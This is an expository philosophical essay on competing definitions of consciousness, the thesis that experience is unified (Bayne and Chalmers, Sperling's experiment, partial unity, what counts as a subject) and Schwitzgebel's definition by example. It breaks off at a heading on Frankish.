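# Consciousness as unified experience: competing definitions and their dependence on the observer's assumptions

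## What "consciousness" is used to mean, and where unity comes in

Consciousness is subjective experience, broadly understood to include everything from being awake and able to feel anything at all to what it is like to have one particular sensation. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026) start from roughly that definition in *Consciousness*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science. It is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves most questions open. From the seventeenth century to the late nineteenth, most European philosophers took consciousness to be what makes a thing mental. Behaviourist psychologists, who studied only stimuli and observable behaviour, pushed the subject out of much of psychology in the early twentieth century, and it became a major topic again only in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers still have no agreed theory of consciousness, or even an agreed meaning for the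 word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists six senses in which a creature can be conscious and another six in which a mental state can, and privileges none of them.

A woman reading by an open window sees the print, hears a blackbird in the garden and feels an ache in her knee. She is conscious in several senses of the word, but in other cases only some of those senses apply.

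She is awake, which is what a paramedic means by "conscious". Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, call this creature consciousness, the condition of a person or animal that is awake and responding to its senses rather than asleep, anaesthetised or in a coma. Dreams complicate this definition, since a dreamer is asleep and yet seems to be experiencing something. She is also aware of the book, the bird and the knee. She may be aware of herself too, if it occurs to her that she has been sitting there for an hour. Ned Block (1995), in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, reserves the term "self-consciousness" for this, which he defines as having a concept of oneself and being able to use it to think about oneself.

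So far the word describes the woman, but it can also describe her individual mental states. People perceive some things subliminally, so she might hear the blackbird consciously or unconsciously. Whether a creature is conscious is a separate question from whether its mental states are. Rosenthal and Weisberg suggest that a frog or a lizard might be wide awake without having any conscious mental states. When philosophers and neuroscientists argue about consciousness, they mostly argue about states, and they mainly use "conscious state" in two senses.

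### Experience and access

The best-known formula comes from Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*. He wrote that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if "there is something ...". Most bats find their way by sonar. Nagel assumes that they have experiences, as other mammals do, and asks what this perception is like for the bat. Imagining having webbed arms and spending the day upside down in an attic doesn't help, because it tells a person only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. By "what it is like", Nagel means how things are for the subject, not what they resemble. The formula does not require speech, intelligence or behaviour, so a creature could meet it without showing any sign of it.

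Block calls a state with this property phenomenally conscious. He admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity, and thinks we can only point to examples, such as seeing, hearing, smelling and having a pain. He complains that the philosopher John Searle pointed too loosely, to whatever begins when a person wakes and ends in dreamless sleep, because that includes several different things.

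One of those other things is access consciousness. For Block, a state is access-conscious when its content is available for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He does not require availability for speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. When the reader at the window concludes from the blackbird's song that it must be nearly evening, or gets up to shut the window, she is using the content of an access-conscious state. The way the song sounds to her is an aspect of phenomenal consciousness.

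Experience and access usually occur together. To separate them, Block imagines someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. In his account, this person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. Block concedes that the example relies on introspection, and a sceptic could answer that the person's brain registered the drill before noon but the person did not experience the noise until then.

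The opposite case builds on blindsight, in which some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess correctly, when pressed to choose, whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagines such a patient learning to prompt himself to guess. Knowledge of the line then simply comes to him, as the time of day does to some people, and he can reason from it and talk about it while insisting that he has no visual experience of the line. Block knew of no real patient like this. The two cases show at most that the concepts differ, and some critics, including Kobes (1995) in *Access and what it is like*, deny that they show one kind of consciousness occurring without the other.

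Even so, the distinction helps expose a flaw in one argument about the function of consciousness. Several writers had argued that because blindsight patients lack consciousness of what lies in the blind field and cannot use the information on their own initiative, the function of consciousness must be to make information usable. Block replies that these patients lack both experience and access, so their failure cannot show which absence is responsible, and that it is trivial to say access makes information usable. He compares the confusion to that of seventeenth-century Florentine experimenters who used a single word for heat and temperature. Block recounts that the first of two heat sources came out hotter when they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but the second came out hotter when they measured how much ice each melted in a given time.

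The confusion over "consciousness" is harder to clear up, because people disagree about which of Block's two concepts the word should name. One referee of his article thought it should name access, while another could not see why anyone would call access a kind of consciousness at all. Usage may vary even more outside academic philosophy. Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*, reports interviews with a couple of dozen people who meant surprisingly different things by the word. However, he steered them away from near-synonyms such as "awareness" and "experience" and asked them to describe the structure of the process instead, so some people who would have agreed on the synonyms probably gave different answers.

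### Five definitions and a newborn

Three more definitions compete with those based on experience and access. Defenders of higher-order theories define a conscious state as one that its owner is aware of being in. Defenders of integrated information theory (IIT) identify consciousness with a system's integrated cause-effect structure, roughly the way its parts affect one another as a whole, and measure the amount of consciousness as phi. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) grew out of a model by the neuroscientist Bernard Baars. Its defenders call a content conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available to many processes at once.

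A newborn makes a useful test. Suppose that a nurse has just pricked her heel for a blood sample, and she cries.

| Definition | What counts as conscious | What it leaves out | The newborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Any state there is something it is like to be in | Processing that feels like nothing, however useful | Conscious if the prick hurts; her cry is evidence of that, short of proof |
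| Access | States whose content is ready for reasoning and deliberate control of behaviour | Experience its owner cannot yet use, such as the drill before noon | Doubtful: she needs no speech, but she shows little reasoning or deliberate control |
| Self-awareness | States their owner is aware of being in | Pain in a creature with no awareness of its own states | Probably not, if this takes a concept of self; possibly, if something simpler will do |
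| Integrated whole | Systems whose parts form a single cause-effect structure | Systems in which signals run only forwards, even clever ones | Depends on how her brain is organised, whatever she does |
| Wide broadcast | Contents that reach many systems across the brain | Contents that stay inside one specialised area | Depends on how far the signal from her heel spreads |

Defining consciousness as self-awareness has the most awkward consequences. In the mirror test, experimenters paint a coloured spot on the forehead of an anaesthetised chimpanzee. When it wakes and looks in a mirror, it usually tries to wipe the spot off. Monkeys do not, and Block notes that human babies show nothing similar until the second half of their second year. Hardly anyone believes that a one-year-old with a burnt hand feels nothing, but that would follow if consciousness required passing the test. Defenders of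 the definition probably have to accept a less demanding form of self-awareness. Sergent and de Vignemont observe that even what higher-order theorists require may be beyond young infants.

The definitions in the table answer more than one question. "Experience" names the thing that needs explaining, while "wide broadcast" describes a process that might explain it. A person can hold both, and many defenders of broadcast do, arguing that there is nothing it is like to be in a state that the brain fails to broadcast. Block complains that writers move from one to the other without making that argument. Baars announced a theory of the reader's private experience, including toothaches, and then, in Block's judgement, supplied a model of access.

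### Why writers add unity

Only one row of the table mentions a whole, yet many writers treat unity as central. In *Consciousness* (2000), Searle names "unified qualitative subjectivity" as the essential trait that a science of consciousness has to explain. In the passage quoted in Closer To Truth's *Searle's Biological Naturalism*, he says that at any moment a person experiences all of her conscious states as part of a single field. The example of the reader at the window shows the appeal of this view. If one person saw the page, a second heard the birdsong and a third felt the ache, all three experiences would exist, but nobody would have the reader's combined experience. A list of her sensations therefore leaves out the fact that they occur together and for her. Descartes called the conscious mind "quite single and complete", and the proponents of IIT make integration one of their theory's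 axioms. This leaves open what the unity consists in, since experiencing things together may differ from being able to report them together.

### Three ways a definition can depend on an observer

If consciousness is defined as unified experience, then divided experience is impossible by definition, and no patient, however strange, could be a case of it. Whoever writes such a definition has built a theory into its wording and so settled a question that seemed to need investigation, which is one way an observer's assumptions can enter a definition.

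Rosenthal and Weisberg bring this charge against Nagel, Block and others whose concept of consciousness, as they read it, rules out any explanation in other terms. Anyone who starts with that concept will face the hard problem of explaining why physical processes are accompanied by experience at all, because the definition already contains it. The same charge can be made against other theories. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme would define consciousness by recurrent processing, in which signals in the sensory cortex run back as well as forward. He would stop treating people's reports as the criterion, and he accepts that a machine with such processing would be conscious. Critics of IIT suspect that its axioms were chosen with the theory in view. Rosenthal is himself a leading higher-order theorist, whose theory starts from the premise that we are aware of being in our conscious states. He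 and Weisberg present this premise as an everyday observation, but anyone persuaded by Block's drill example would probably dispute it.

People who agree on the wording still have to decide what would show that it applies, and here **assumptions decide which evidence counts**. Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, imagines a "consciousness meter" that an experimenter could wave at a subject's head. There is no such instrument, and he doubts that there could be. Researchers rely instead on what he calls pre-experimental bridging principles, rules that take them from behaviour to a verdict about experience. The commonest is that someone who says she sees red is having an experience of red. Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues, who worked with monkeys, accepted the press of a bar in place of words. Chalmers proposes a general rule behind such practices,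 that information is conscious when it is directly available for the global control of behaviour, and sets out the reasoning in three lines:

1. Consciousness goes with global availability (the bridging principle).
2. Global availability goes with some neural process N (the laboratory finding).
3. So consciousness goes with N.

Experiments bear on the second line but cannot test the first, because that would require a measure of consciousness independent of availability, which the missing meter would have supplied. As Chalmers points out, researchers who reason this way will therefore always end up with some mechanism of global availability. Someone who thinks we can experience more than we can access may accept all their recordings and still reject the conclusion. Chalmers regards trust in verbal reports as a fairly safe assumption, and for talking adults it surely is. A newborn can't give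 reports, so a researcher has to choose some other principle before the newborn's brain activity can count as evidence for or against anything.

The last and more radical possibility is that **the fact itself varies with the observer**. A passenger on a smooth-running train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and there is no further fact about whether she is really moving. In *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness*, Lahav and Neemeh (2022) argue similarly that a system has or lacks phenomenal consciousness only relative to some observer. The experience can be observed in the system's own frame of reference, while there is only neural activity in the neuroscientist's frame, and both are right. On this view, whether the newborn feels the prick has no answer until someone specifies a frame.

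Kromer (2026), in *Evaluating the biological relevance of the relativistic theory of consciousness*, calls this a purely formal analogy with physics. To change frames in practice, he argues, a scientist would have to read out another person's neural pattern and install it in his own brain, where it would interact with his own memories. Lahav and Neemeh agree that nobody can do this now and claim only that the laws of nature allow it. Kromer's objection therefore leaves the theory untested but doesn't refute it. A deeper worry is that the passenger and the people on the platform measure the same quantity, velocity, and can convert one reading into the other, whereas the dispute is over whether experience and neural activity are related in this way at all.

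A milder version comes from List (2024), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*. "I am in pain" can be true from the reader's perspective and false from her neighbour's, while "the reader is in pain" is true from both. List calls the former a first-person fact and argues that anyone who believes in such facts must give up one of three other plausible claims: that there is more than one conscious subject, that all the facts of a world can hold together, or that there is only one world. The claims conflict because no single perspective could contain both "I am in state X" and "I am in state Y", where X and Y are the complete conscious states of two different people. List (2022), in *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, gives up the claim that there is only one world and proposes a separate world centred on each subject. A critic can reject first-person facts by saying that "I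 am in pain", spoken by the reader, just restates the third-person fact about her. List replies that a fact which changes with perspective cannot reduce to facts that do not.

For List, then, whether the newborn is in pain has the same answer for everyone, while for Lahav and Neemeh the answer can differ between observers. Nagel agrees with List. He ties experience to a point of view, but he also says that facts about experience are "perfectly objective" in the sense that one person can know the quality of another's experience. In his example, a bat has its experience regardless of who observes it, though humans have difficulty conceiving of that experience.

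## What it means for experience to be unified

Philosophers used the unity of consciousness to argue about what minds are made of long before they asked what that unity consists in. In *Meditation VI*, Descartes observes that a body is by its nature always divisible, whereas he can distinguish no parts in himself when he considers himself only as a thinking thing. He concludes that the mind is not material. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), he thought this argument would have been enough even if he had not already proved the point in another way.

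The argument concludes that the mind has no parts because it finds none, but a thing could easily have parts that it cannot detect by looking inward. Kant objected on different grounds. He accepted that thoughts scattered among several beings do not add up to one whole thought, but he denied that the one being who has the whole thought must therefore have no parts. He thought several components acting together might produce a unified consciousness, and that this would be no more mysterious than something without components producing it. He concluded that we cannot tell from a mind's unity what kind of thing it is. He cared more about what a mind has to do to achieve unity. In his view, a mind can tie the objects of its experience together into one experience of a world only by applying certain basic concepts to them, which he sorted under quantity, quality, relation and modality (the last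 includes possibility and necessity).

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), gave the best-known version of the argument that separate thoughts do not add up to a unified experience. He imagines twelve men who are each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together, and however hard each thinks of his word, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence".

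None of James's twelve men experiences the twelve words together or understands the sentence. A woman looking at twelve printed words of Hungarian, a language she doesn't know, experiences the words together but doesn't understand them. The difference matters because the philosophers Andrew Brook and Paul Raymont use James's example against the view that experiences are unified by being parts of a larger experience. They argue that merely combining experiences does not produce an experience of the combination. In *Phenomenal Unity*, a chapter of his book on the unity of consciousness, Bayne (2010) defends the view they attack. He agrees with their premise but replies that he is explaining only what it is to have experiences together, not how someone gets from the words to the sentence.

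### Four kinds of unity

Philosophers have used "unity" in so many senses that one could affirm it and another deny it without disagreeing. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) look for a sense that makes the unity thesis worth arguing about. The thesis is that all the experiences a subject has at one time are necessarily unified. Because of the word "necessarily", one possible subject with disunified experiences would refute it, even if no such subject has ever lived.

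Two experiences have objectual unity when the subject experiences them as directed at the same object. The reader at the window sees the blackness and the shape of a printed letter as belonging to one letter. A hallucinated letter would also count, because objectual unity depends on how things seem to her. If an echo made a car's engine seem to roar behind her while she watched the car in front, her experiences of the sight and the sound would lack objectual unity, although both came from the car. In this sense of unity, the unity thesis is plainly false, because the blackbird's song and the ache in her knee do not seem to belong to a single object.

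Spatial unity requires only that a person experience things as being in the same space, so that she can compare their positions. For example, she experiences the bird as outside and her knee as under the book. Nearly everything she perceives meets this requirement, but a mood of melancholy or a thought about philosophy may not represent anything as having a location, so the thesis that all her experiences are unified is again false.

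Experiences have subject unity when they belong to the same subject at the same time. If this is what unity means, the thesis that all of a subject's experiences at one time are unified is trivially true, because it means only that the subject has all those experiences at that time.

Bayne and Chalmers therefore settle on subsumptive unity, in which a single conscious state includes, or "subsumes", both experiences. The reader's seeing and hearing belong to one perceptual experience, and her perceptions, aches, moods and thoughts all belong to her total conscious state. The contents need not fit together. She could think two contradictory thoughts while her knee hurt, and all three would still belong to one total experience. The experiences also need not depend on one area of the brain or form a continuous stream over time.

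### Access to each and access to both

A state can be conscious in the access sense or the phenomenal sense, so subsumptive unity also has two versions. Here, Acc(P) means that the subject has access to the content P, and states A and B have the contents P and Q.

- A and B have **access unity** when Acc(P ∧ Q), meaning that the subject can report and use the two contents jointly.
- A and B have **phenomenal unity** when there is something it is like to have A and B together, and this includes what it is like to have A and what it is like to have B.

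People rely on access unity all the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone aware of both her computer and the car in her driveway can say whether the car is the same colour as an icon on the screen. She could not make this comparison if she only had access to the two colours separately.

The access version of the unity thesis is that, necessarily, if Acc(P) and Acc(Q), then Acc(P ∧ Q). A counterexample would be a possible subject with Acc(P) and Acc(Q) but not Acc(P ∧ Q), and the idea of such a subject involves no contradiction. Similarly, a man with one coin can buy either tea or coffee but not both. Any mind with a narrow channel between perception and report could be in the same position, and Bayne and Chalmers think a famous experiment shows that human minds are like this.

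Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, wanted to measure how much people see in a single glance. Observers in earlier experiments had insisted that they saw more letters than they could report afterwards. He trained five observers and showed them cards for 50 milliseconds each. The fullest cards had three rows of four symbols, each with two letters and two numerals. When they had to write down the whole card, observers got an average of 4.3 of the twelve symbols right.

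Sperling then changed the task. A high, middle or low tone sounded as the flash ended, and the observer wrote down only the top, middle or bottom row. Because observers could not know in advance which row they would have to report, he treated that row as a random sample of what they had available. Multiplying the average score of about 3.0 symbols by three gave 9.1 of the twelve symbols. When the tone sounded a second after the flash ended, accuracy fell to 38%, which implies that fewer than five symbols were still available.

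Bayne and Chalmers report slightly different figures for this experiment: an exposure of 250 milliseconds, 3.3 of the four letters in a cued row, and 4.5 of twelve letters overall. The exposure time looks like a mistake, but a harmless one, since Sperling found that exposures from 15 to 500 milliseconds made no systematic difference to how many letters people could report. The figure of 4.5 is roughly his upper limit for the average observer across all his materials. The figure of 3.3 matches his result when the tone sounded just before the flash, which let observers simply attend to the right row. The fairer figure for the argument is therefore 3.0, which is still enough because two rows at three symbols each make six, more than observers could report at once.

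On the natural reading, an observer just after the flash has access to any one row but not to two rows together. Bayne and Chalmers admit that the observer may instead have brief access to everything and lose most of it while reporting. This hardly affects their conclusion, because the access thesis is a claim about what is necessary, and a mind with the bottleneck they describe is surely possible, whether or not Sperling's observers had one.

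The phenomenal version still holds, whether the observers experienced twelve sharp symbols or twelve hazy patches. In either case, Bayne and Chalmers argue, there was presumably something it was like to see the whole array, and this included what it was like to see each part. An opponent would have to say that every symbol looked sharp while the array as a whole looked blurred, and Bayne and Chalmers see no reason to believe that. They think it somewhat more likely that the observers experienced all the details. If so, the observers experienced the whole array but could not access it as a whole, which means that complex contents can be phenomenally conscious without being access conscious.

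This is an argument from plausibility, since Sperling counted the symbols that people wrote on a grid and did not measure whether their experiences occurred together. His experiment can provide evidence against access unity, but not for or against phenomenal unity. Bayne and Chalmers rely on the same distinction when they suggest that split-brain patients may have lost only access unity.

### How one experience can include another

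As a rough definition, Bayne and Chalmers suggest that a conscious state A subsumes a state B when what it is like to have A and B together is the same as what it is like to have A. The relation resembles that of a whole to its parts. If A subsumes B and B subsumes C, then A subsumes C, and two different states cannot subsume each other. Every state also subsumes itself, so the total experience needs no larger experience to unify it with its parts, which prevents a regress.

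They then try to replace this relation with a more familiar one from logic. State P *entails* state Q when no subject could be in P without being in Q. Seeing a red book while hearing a bird sing entails seeing a red book. An experience entails every experience it subsumes, but it can also entail one it does not subsume. Someone might have two pains that feel exactly alike. Each pain then entails the other, because they are states of the same type, but neither subsumes the other. The Kanizsa figure may be another example. Its circles make people see the edges of a triangle that nobody has drawn. Perhaps no one could see edges in quite that way without seeing the circles. The experience of the edges would then entail something about the experience of the circles without subsuming it.

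Bayne and Chalmers deal with these cases by first considering only subjects who have no such experiences. In these subjects, a state that entails all the others also subsumes them. Bayne and Chalmers then argue that duplicate pains and figures like Kanizsa's are not the sort of thing that could break up a unity that otherwise always holds, so they can restate the thesis in purely logical terms. Let C be the conjunction of all a subject's phenomenal states at a time, that is, the state of being in every one of them, and suppose she has a total phenomenal state T that entails each of them.

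1. T entails every state in the conjunction, so T entails C.
2. T is itself one of her phenomenal states, so C entails T.
3. If states that entail each other are the same state, then T = C.

A subject has a total experience exactly when the conjunction of all her experiences is itself an experience. In mathematical terms, this is the claim that her phenomenal states are closed under conjunction. Many classes of states are not. Talking with Ann is a state of talking with a particular person, and so is talking with Bob, but talking with both is not. Someone can also believe P and believe Q, in separate compartments of her mind, without believing P-and-Q. If experiences differ from beliefs in this respect, that is a substantive fact about experience.

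Philosophers who accept that the reader has a total experience still disagree about its structure. Bayne holds that the reader's experiences of the song and the print are literally parts of that total experience. He defines an experience as the event of a subject's having a certain phenomenal property at a certain time. On his view, the experience of tasting a strawberry contains experiences of tanginess and sweetness and is itself part of some larger experience.

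Michael Tye denies that there are any such parts. He thinks a person normally has only one experience at a time, which lasts from waking until she next loses consciousness. The song and the print are unified because both enter into its content. He compares the supposed parts of an experience to regions of a cloud, which are not themselves clouds. Bayne replies that experiences are events, and events often contain events of the same kind, as a battle may contain smaller battles. It is also natural to say that someone with a headache at breakfast and another at bedtime had two headache experiences. Tye can describe these as two stages of one experience, but Bayne thinks such stages are effectively experiences, and the disagreement then starts to look verbal.

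Tye's regress argument is more serious. He says that if unity were a relation between experiences, the subject would have to experience that relation too, or it would make no difference to what her experience was like. But then something would have to unify this extra experience with the rest, and so on without end. Bayne answers that unity is a way of having experiences, not a further thing that one experiences. This seems right, since the order of notes similarly changes how a tune sounds without being an additional note.

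Barry Dainton starts from the relation between experiences instead of from the whole. He takes "co-consciousness", the relation of being experienced together, as basic and does not try to define it, but it is not obvious that Bayne explains more. In *Unity, Mereology and Connectivity*, Masrour objects that Bayne never says under what conditions several experiences make up a whole. Without such an account, it is unclear whether forming a whole explains the unity of experiences or the reverse.

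Masrour proposes instead that chains of experienced relations hold a person's experiences together. For example, someone in a bar who hears the music as coming from behind the bartender experiences a relation between a sound and a sight, and other such relations connect the rest of their experiences. He tests the two views on a mind that contains only the sight of a red wall, a feeling of sadness and the thought that broccoli is healthy, with no experienced relation between any of them. Bayne seems committed to saying that these could be unified, while on Masrour's view they could not be. Masrour concedes that it isn't clear whether we can conceive of such a mind. Wiese (2017), in *How to solve the problem of phenomenal unity*, also rejects explanations that appeal to a single global conscious state, arguing that they fail to solve the problem and create new ones.

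### Partial unity

Suppose a subject has three experiences, A, B and C, at once. A is unified with B, and B with C, but A is not unified with C. If this is possible, the unity thesis is false, because a subject could have A and C at once without their being unified.

Something similar may happen over time. Someone who hears the notes do, re, mi may hear do and re within one brief experienced present and re and mi within the next, but never do and mi together. It is much harder to see how unity could break down this way among simultaneous experiences, though the philosopher Michael Lockwood proposed that it might, partly with split-brain patients in mind.

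Susan Hurley argued that no one could tell from what their experience is like that it was only partially unified. She compared two cases. In the first, one person feels hot while seeing red and another feels dizzy while seeing red. In the second, a single person has all three experiences, and her experience of red is unified with her feeling of heat and with her dizziness, but the heat and dizziness are not unified with each other. In both cases there is something it is like to have each of these pairs of experiences together, and nothing it is like to have all three together. Hurley concluded that unity must depend partly on something objective, beyond what experience is like. She also thought that our failure to imagine partial unity proves little, because there would be nothing it is like to be partially unified.

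Bayne and Chalmers reply that they can describe the difference in terms of experience. Each of the two people has a state that subsumes everything she experiences, and the partially unified person has no such state. This is correct, but applying the test requires already knowing whether there are two subjects or one.

Bayne and Chalmers have more trouble with a subject who has two exactly similar experiences of red, one unified with heat and the other with dizziness. They accept that what it is like to be her may be the same as if a single experience of red were unified with both. They could settle for distinguishing unity from disunity, but not one kind of disunity from another, or they could appeal to the number of experiences of red. But they admit that the subject might be unable to discover that number by introspection. The structure of her consciousness would then depend on a fact that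 neither she nor anyone questioning her could learn from what she noticed.

Experience is partially unified if experience A is unified with B, and B with C, but A is not unified with C. Lockwood suggested that we could conceive of this by imagining A with B, and then B with C. Bayne objects that imagining an experience from the inside means reproducing its structure, so imagining the two pairs in succession yields only one experience followed by another. He agrees that nobody can imagine being partially unified, but he doubts that this matters much, since nobody can imagine being a bat either.

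Bayne also distinguishes seeing that something is impossible, as with a square circle, from failing to see that it is possible. Bayne and Chalmers had suspected that partial unity was incoherent. Seven years later, Bayne puts it in the second category and keeps it as a suspect but usable model. He gives a good reason for this. Someone who reflects on her own experience and finds it unified has no obvious way to tell whether that unity is essential to consciousness or just a result of how her brain happens to work.

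The case could also involve two subjects, one with experiences A and B and the other with B and C, so that B belongs to both. James called the breaches between different people's thoughts "the most absolute breaches in nature", and most philosophers have assumed that no experience could have two owners. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, argues that one could, though probably only where the subjects overlap, as a whole brain and one of its hemispheres might. Each subject's experiences would then be fully unified, so the case would be compatible with the unity thesis. The same three experiences, related in the same way, would refute the thesis if they all belonged to one subject.

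### Theories that the thesis would rule out

If a subject's experiences are closed under conjunction, meaning that a subject who has any two experiences also has a single experience combining them, then whatever a theorist identifies with experience must be closed under conjunction too. Bayne and Chalmers use this requirement to test theories of consciousness, and several prominent ones fail.

According to higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious if and only if its owner has a suitable thought that she is in it. But someone could think "I am in A" and "I am in B" without thinking "I am in A and B". She is even less likely to always have one enormous thought covering every state she is in. So if the theory is true, her conscious states need not be unified, and the unity thesis is false. The same goes for theories that replace the higher-order thought with an inner perception.

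Many representationalists hold that a state is conscious when it represents something and plays a certain functional role, usually one involving access and control. Sperling's experiment suggests how this view conflicts with the unity thesis, since each of two contents can be available while their conjunction is not. Bayne and Chalmers expect many other functionalist theories to have the same difficulty, though the details will vary. They also doubt that information integration in the brain could explain the thesis, because that integration could have been absent, whereas the thesis claims that unity is necessary.

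Defenders of these theories can reject the unity thesis, though this means denying a strong intuition. They can also limit it to normal human beings, or stipulate that any conjunction of conscious states is itself conscious, which would secure unity only by stipulation. Duindam (2019), in *On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis*, offers higher-order theorists a better reply. They can insist that a thought of the form "I am in A and B" always accompanies the separate thoughts about A and B but is usually unconscious, as higher-order thoughts are on their theory. David Rosenthal already allows a single higher-order thought to cover many states. This reply makes the theory consistent with unity, but higher-order theorists still have to explain why the combined thought must always be present.

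Bayne and Chalmers do not claim to have proved the thesis, and they say they are not certain it is true. They speculate that total experiences might be basic, with particular sights and pains existing only as aspects of them. Nothing would then have to join the particular experiences together, and unity would be part of the idea of a conscious state.

### What counts as a subject

The thesis concerns the experiences of a *subject*, a word Bayne and Chalmers do not define. Duindam argues that every plausible definition makes the thesis trivial, and that the definitions that avoid this are either unacceptable or change the topic.

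| Meaning of "subject" | What the thesis then claims | Duindam's objection |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Every person's experiences are unified | Too narrow: a conscious being need not be a person |
| A conscious mind | Every unified stream of experience is unified | Trivial, because the only principled way to count minds is to count unified streams |
| A network in which each experience is unified with at least one other | Partial unity never occurs in such a network | Substantive, but works only if we forbid by definition that two subjects share an experience |
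| A human being | No human being has disunified experiences | Substantive, but about one species and not about consciousness in general |

If Duindam is right, the thesis cannot rule out any theory. Suppose higher-order thought theory implied that a person's experiences were often disunified. A defender could keep the thesis by responding that each such person contained several subjects. Split-brain patients could not refute the thesis either, because a defender could give the same response.

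Bayne and Chalmers considered whether unity is part of our concept of a subject. They objected that this would explain why two separate fields of experience must belong to two subjects, but not why experiences form unified fields at all. Duindam agrees that this is a real question, but points out that the unity thesis, understood this way, does not answer it.

The weakest point in Duindam's argument is the claim that only streams of experience provide a principled way to count subjects. A zoologist can count animals in a principled way without knowing anything about their experiences. She cannot assume that each animal has exactly one stream of experience, but a unity thesis about animals would assert this, and it could be false. Duindam would probably agree, but say that this is a different and less general thesis than the one Bayne and Chalmers proposed. His objection therefore succeeds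 against the original wording but leaves open a narrower claim that evidence can test.

Bayne's book defends this narrower kind of claim. He counts each human being as one subject, and he holds that we have no good reason to think a human being's consciousness has ever divided, though he allows that surgery or evolution might one day divide it. Mendelovici (2011), in *Review of Tim Bayne's The Unity of Consciousness*, notes that counting subjects this way makes his task harder, because he cannot explain a patient whose consciousness seems divided by saying that there are two subjects in one skull.

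Mendelovici also objects that Bayne may have made his thesis too easy to defend. Bayne counts experiences by their subject, time and phenomenal character, so by his definition one person cannot have two exactly similar experiences at once. But if a person did have two separate fields of experience, nothing would normally prevent the same sensation from occurring in both. Bayne could then dismiss almost any alleged case of divided consciousness as incoherent before looking at the evidence. Mendelovici says that he uses this argument against only one account of split-brain patients, but she thinks a supposedly empirical thesis should not have such a defence available at all. She suggests counting experiences by stream instead of by subject, but admits that this may be circular if streams can be defined only in terms of experiences.

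This matters more because the positive evidence for the thesis is modest. In another chapter, *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, Bayne writes that the thesis is plausible largely because people judge their overall conscious state to be unified when they introspect. Masrour wonders how anyone could survey a whole field of experience at once, given the limits of working memory. Mendelovici adds that introspection may detect unity well but be unable to detect its absence. She cannot tell by introspection that her experiences are not unified with yours, because she never comes across yours. If one human being had two fields of experience, each might be hidden from the other in the same way. The reader at the window can confirm that the print, the song and the ache occur together, but not that she has no other field of experience.

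## Definitions meant to suit every theory

If consciousness is unified or reportable by definition, no experiment can show otherwise. Researchers who disagree on these points need a definition of consciousness that doesn't favor any of their theories. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tried to write one in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016).

Schwitzgebel first explains why the usual kinds of definition won't work for phenomenal consciousness. A geometer can analyse "rectangle" into simpler concepts, as a flat, four-sided figure with right angles. He thinks phenomenal consciousness has no simpler components, and that even if it has, listing them now would beg the question against researchers who reject the list. A physiologist can define "heart" by its function, as the organ that pumps blood, but researchers disagree about what experience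 does, and some doubt that it does anything. Synonyms such as "qualia" and "stream of experience" don't help, because a reader who suspects that "phenomenal consciousness" implies a dubious doctrine will suspect the same of them.

### Definition by example

Schwitzgebel uses examples instead. Someone could explain "furniture" by listing tables, chairs, desks and lamps, and adding that doors, sinks and vacuum cleaners do not count. The listener would probably then include a dresser and exclude a ballpoint pen, though she might not be able to state a rule.

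His positive examples of consciousness start with sensory experiences, such as the coloured shapes a reader sees when she presses her palms against her closed eyes, or the taste of a drink. Others are imagining the tune of "Happy Birthday", remembering the fear of nearly crashing a car, and recalling the thought "what a jerk!" about somebody rude. He also includes dreams and other people's experiences. His negative examples include the growth of the reader's fingernails and the absorption of fats in her gut. Some are mental, such as her standing readiness to answer "twenty-four" when asked for six times four, or her intention, when she isn't thinking about it, to stop for lunch at 11:45.

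Phenomenal consciousness is then "the most folk psychologically obvious thing or feature" that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack, meaning the feature that anyone with an ordinary understanding of minds would find most obvious. This excludes contrived candidates, such as being conscious within thirty miles of the Earth's surface, and technical ones, such as being accessible to a central workspace. Schwitzgebel keeps disputed cases off both lists, such as whether people constantly feel their feet in their shoes or whether a snail feels a finger on its eyestalk.

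He also sets a "wonderfulness condition", which requires that someone can wonder, at least for a moment, how consciousness relates to reports, behaviour or brain processes. The answer need not be mysterious. Someone can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the horizontal axis, and then notice that the expression equals (x − 1)² + 1, which is never less than 1, so the curve never crosses it. Similarly, consciousness might turn out to be a brain process, so long as the definition alone does not make it one.

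Schwitzgebel admits that the definition still assumes there is a single obvious category for people to find. Similarly, when he draws rectangles in blue ink for his eight-year-old daughter, he assumes she will not conclude that all rectangles are blue. The disagreement among Critch's interviewees does not really test whether adults share such a category, because Critch asked them for an analysis, which Schwitzgebel tells his readers not to attempt.

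The category must also be real. If the positive examples have nothing important in common, the word "consciousness" refers to nothing. Choosing the negative examples involves judgement too. One is a picture flashed for a few milliseconds and then covered by another. Schwitzgebel says the viewer does not experience the first picture. The usual evidence is that viewers say they saw nothing, so someone who thinks people experience more than they can report might want that example removed. Schwitzgebel partly addresses this problem by arguing that if some of the negative examples turn out to be conscious, as some panpsychists believe, "consciousness" could still mean the feature that people wrongly assumed those examples lacked.

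### Frankish's dilemma

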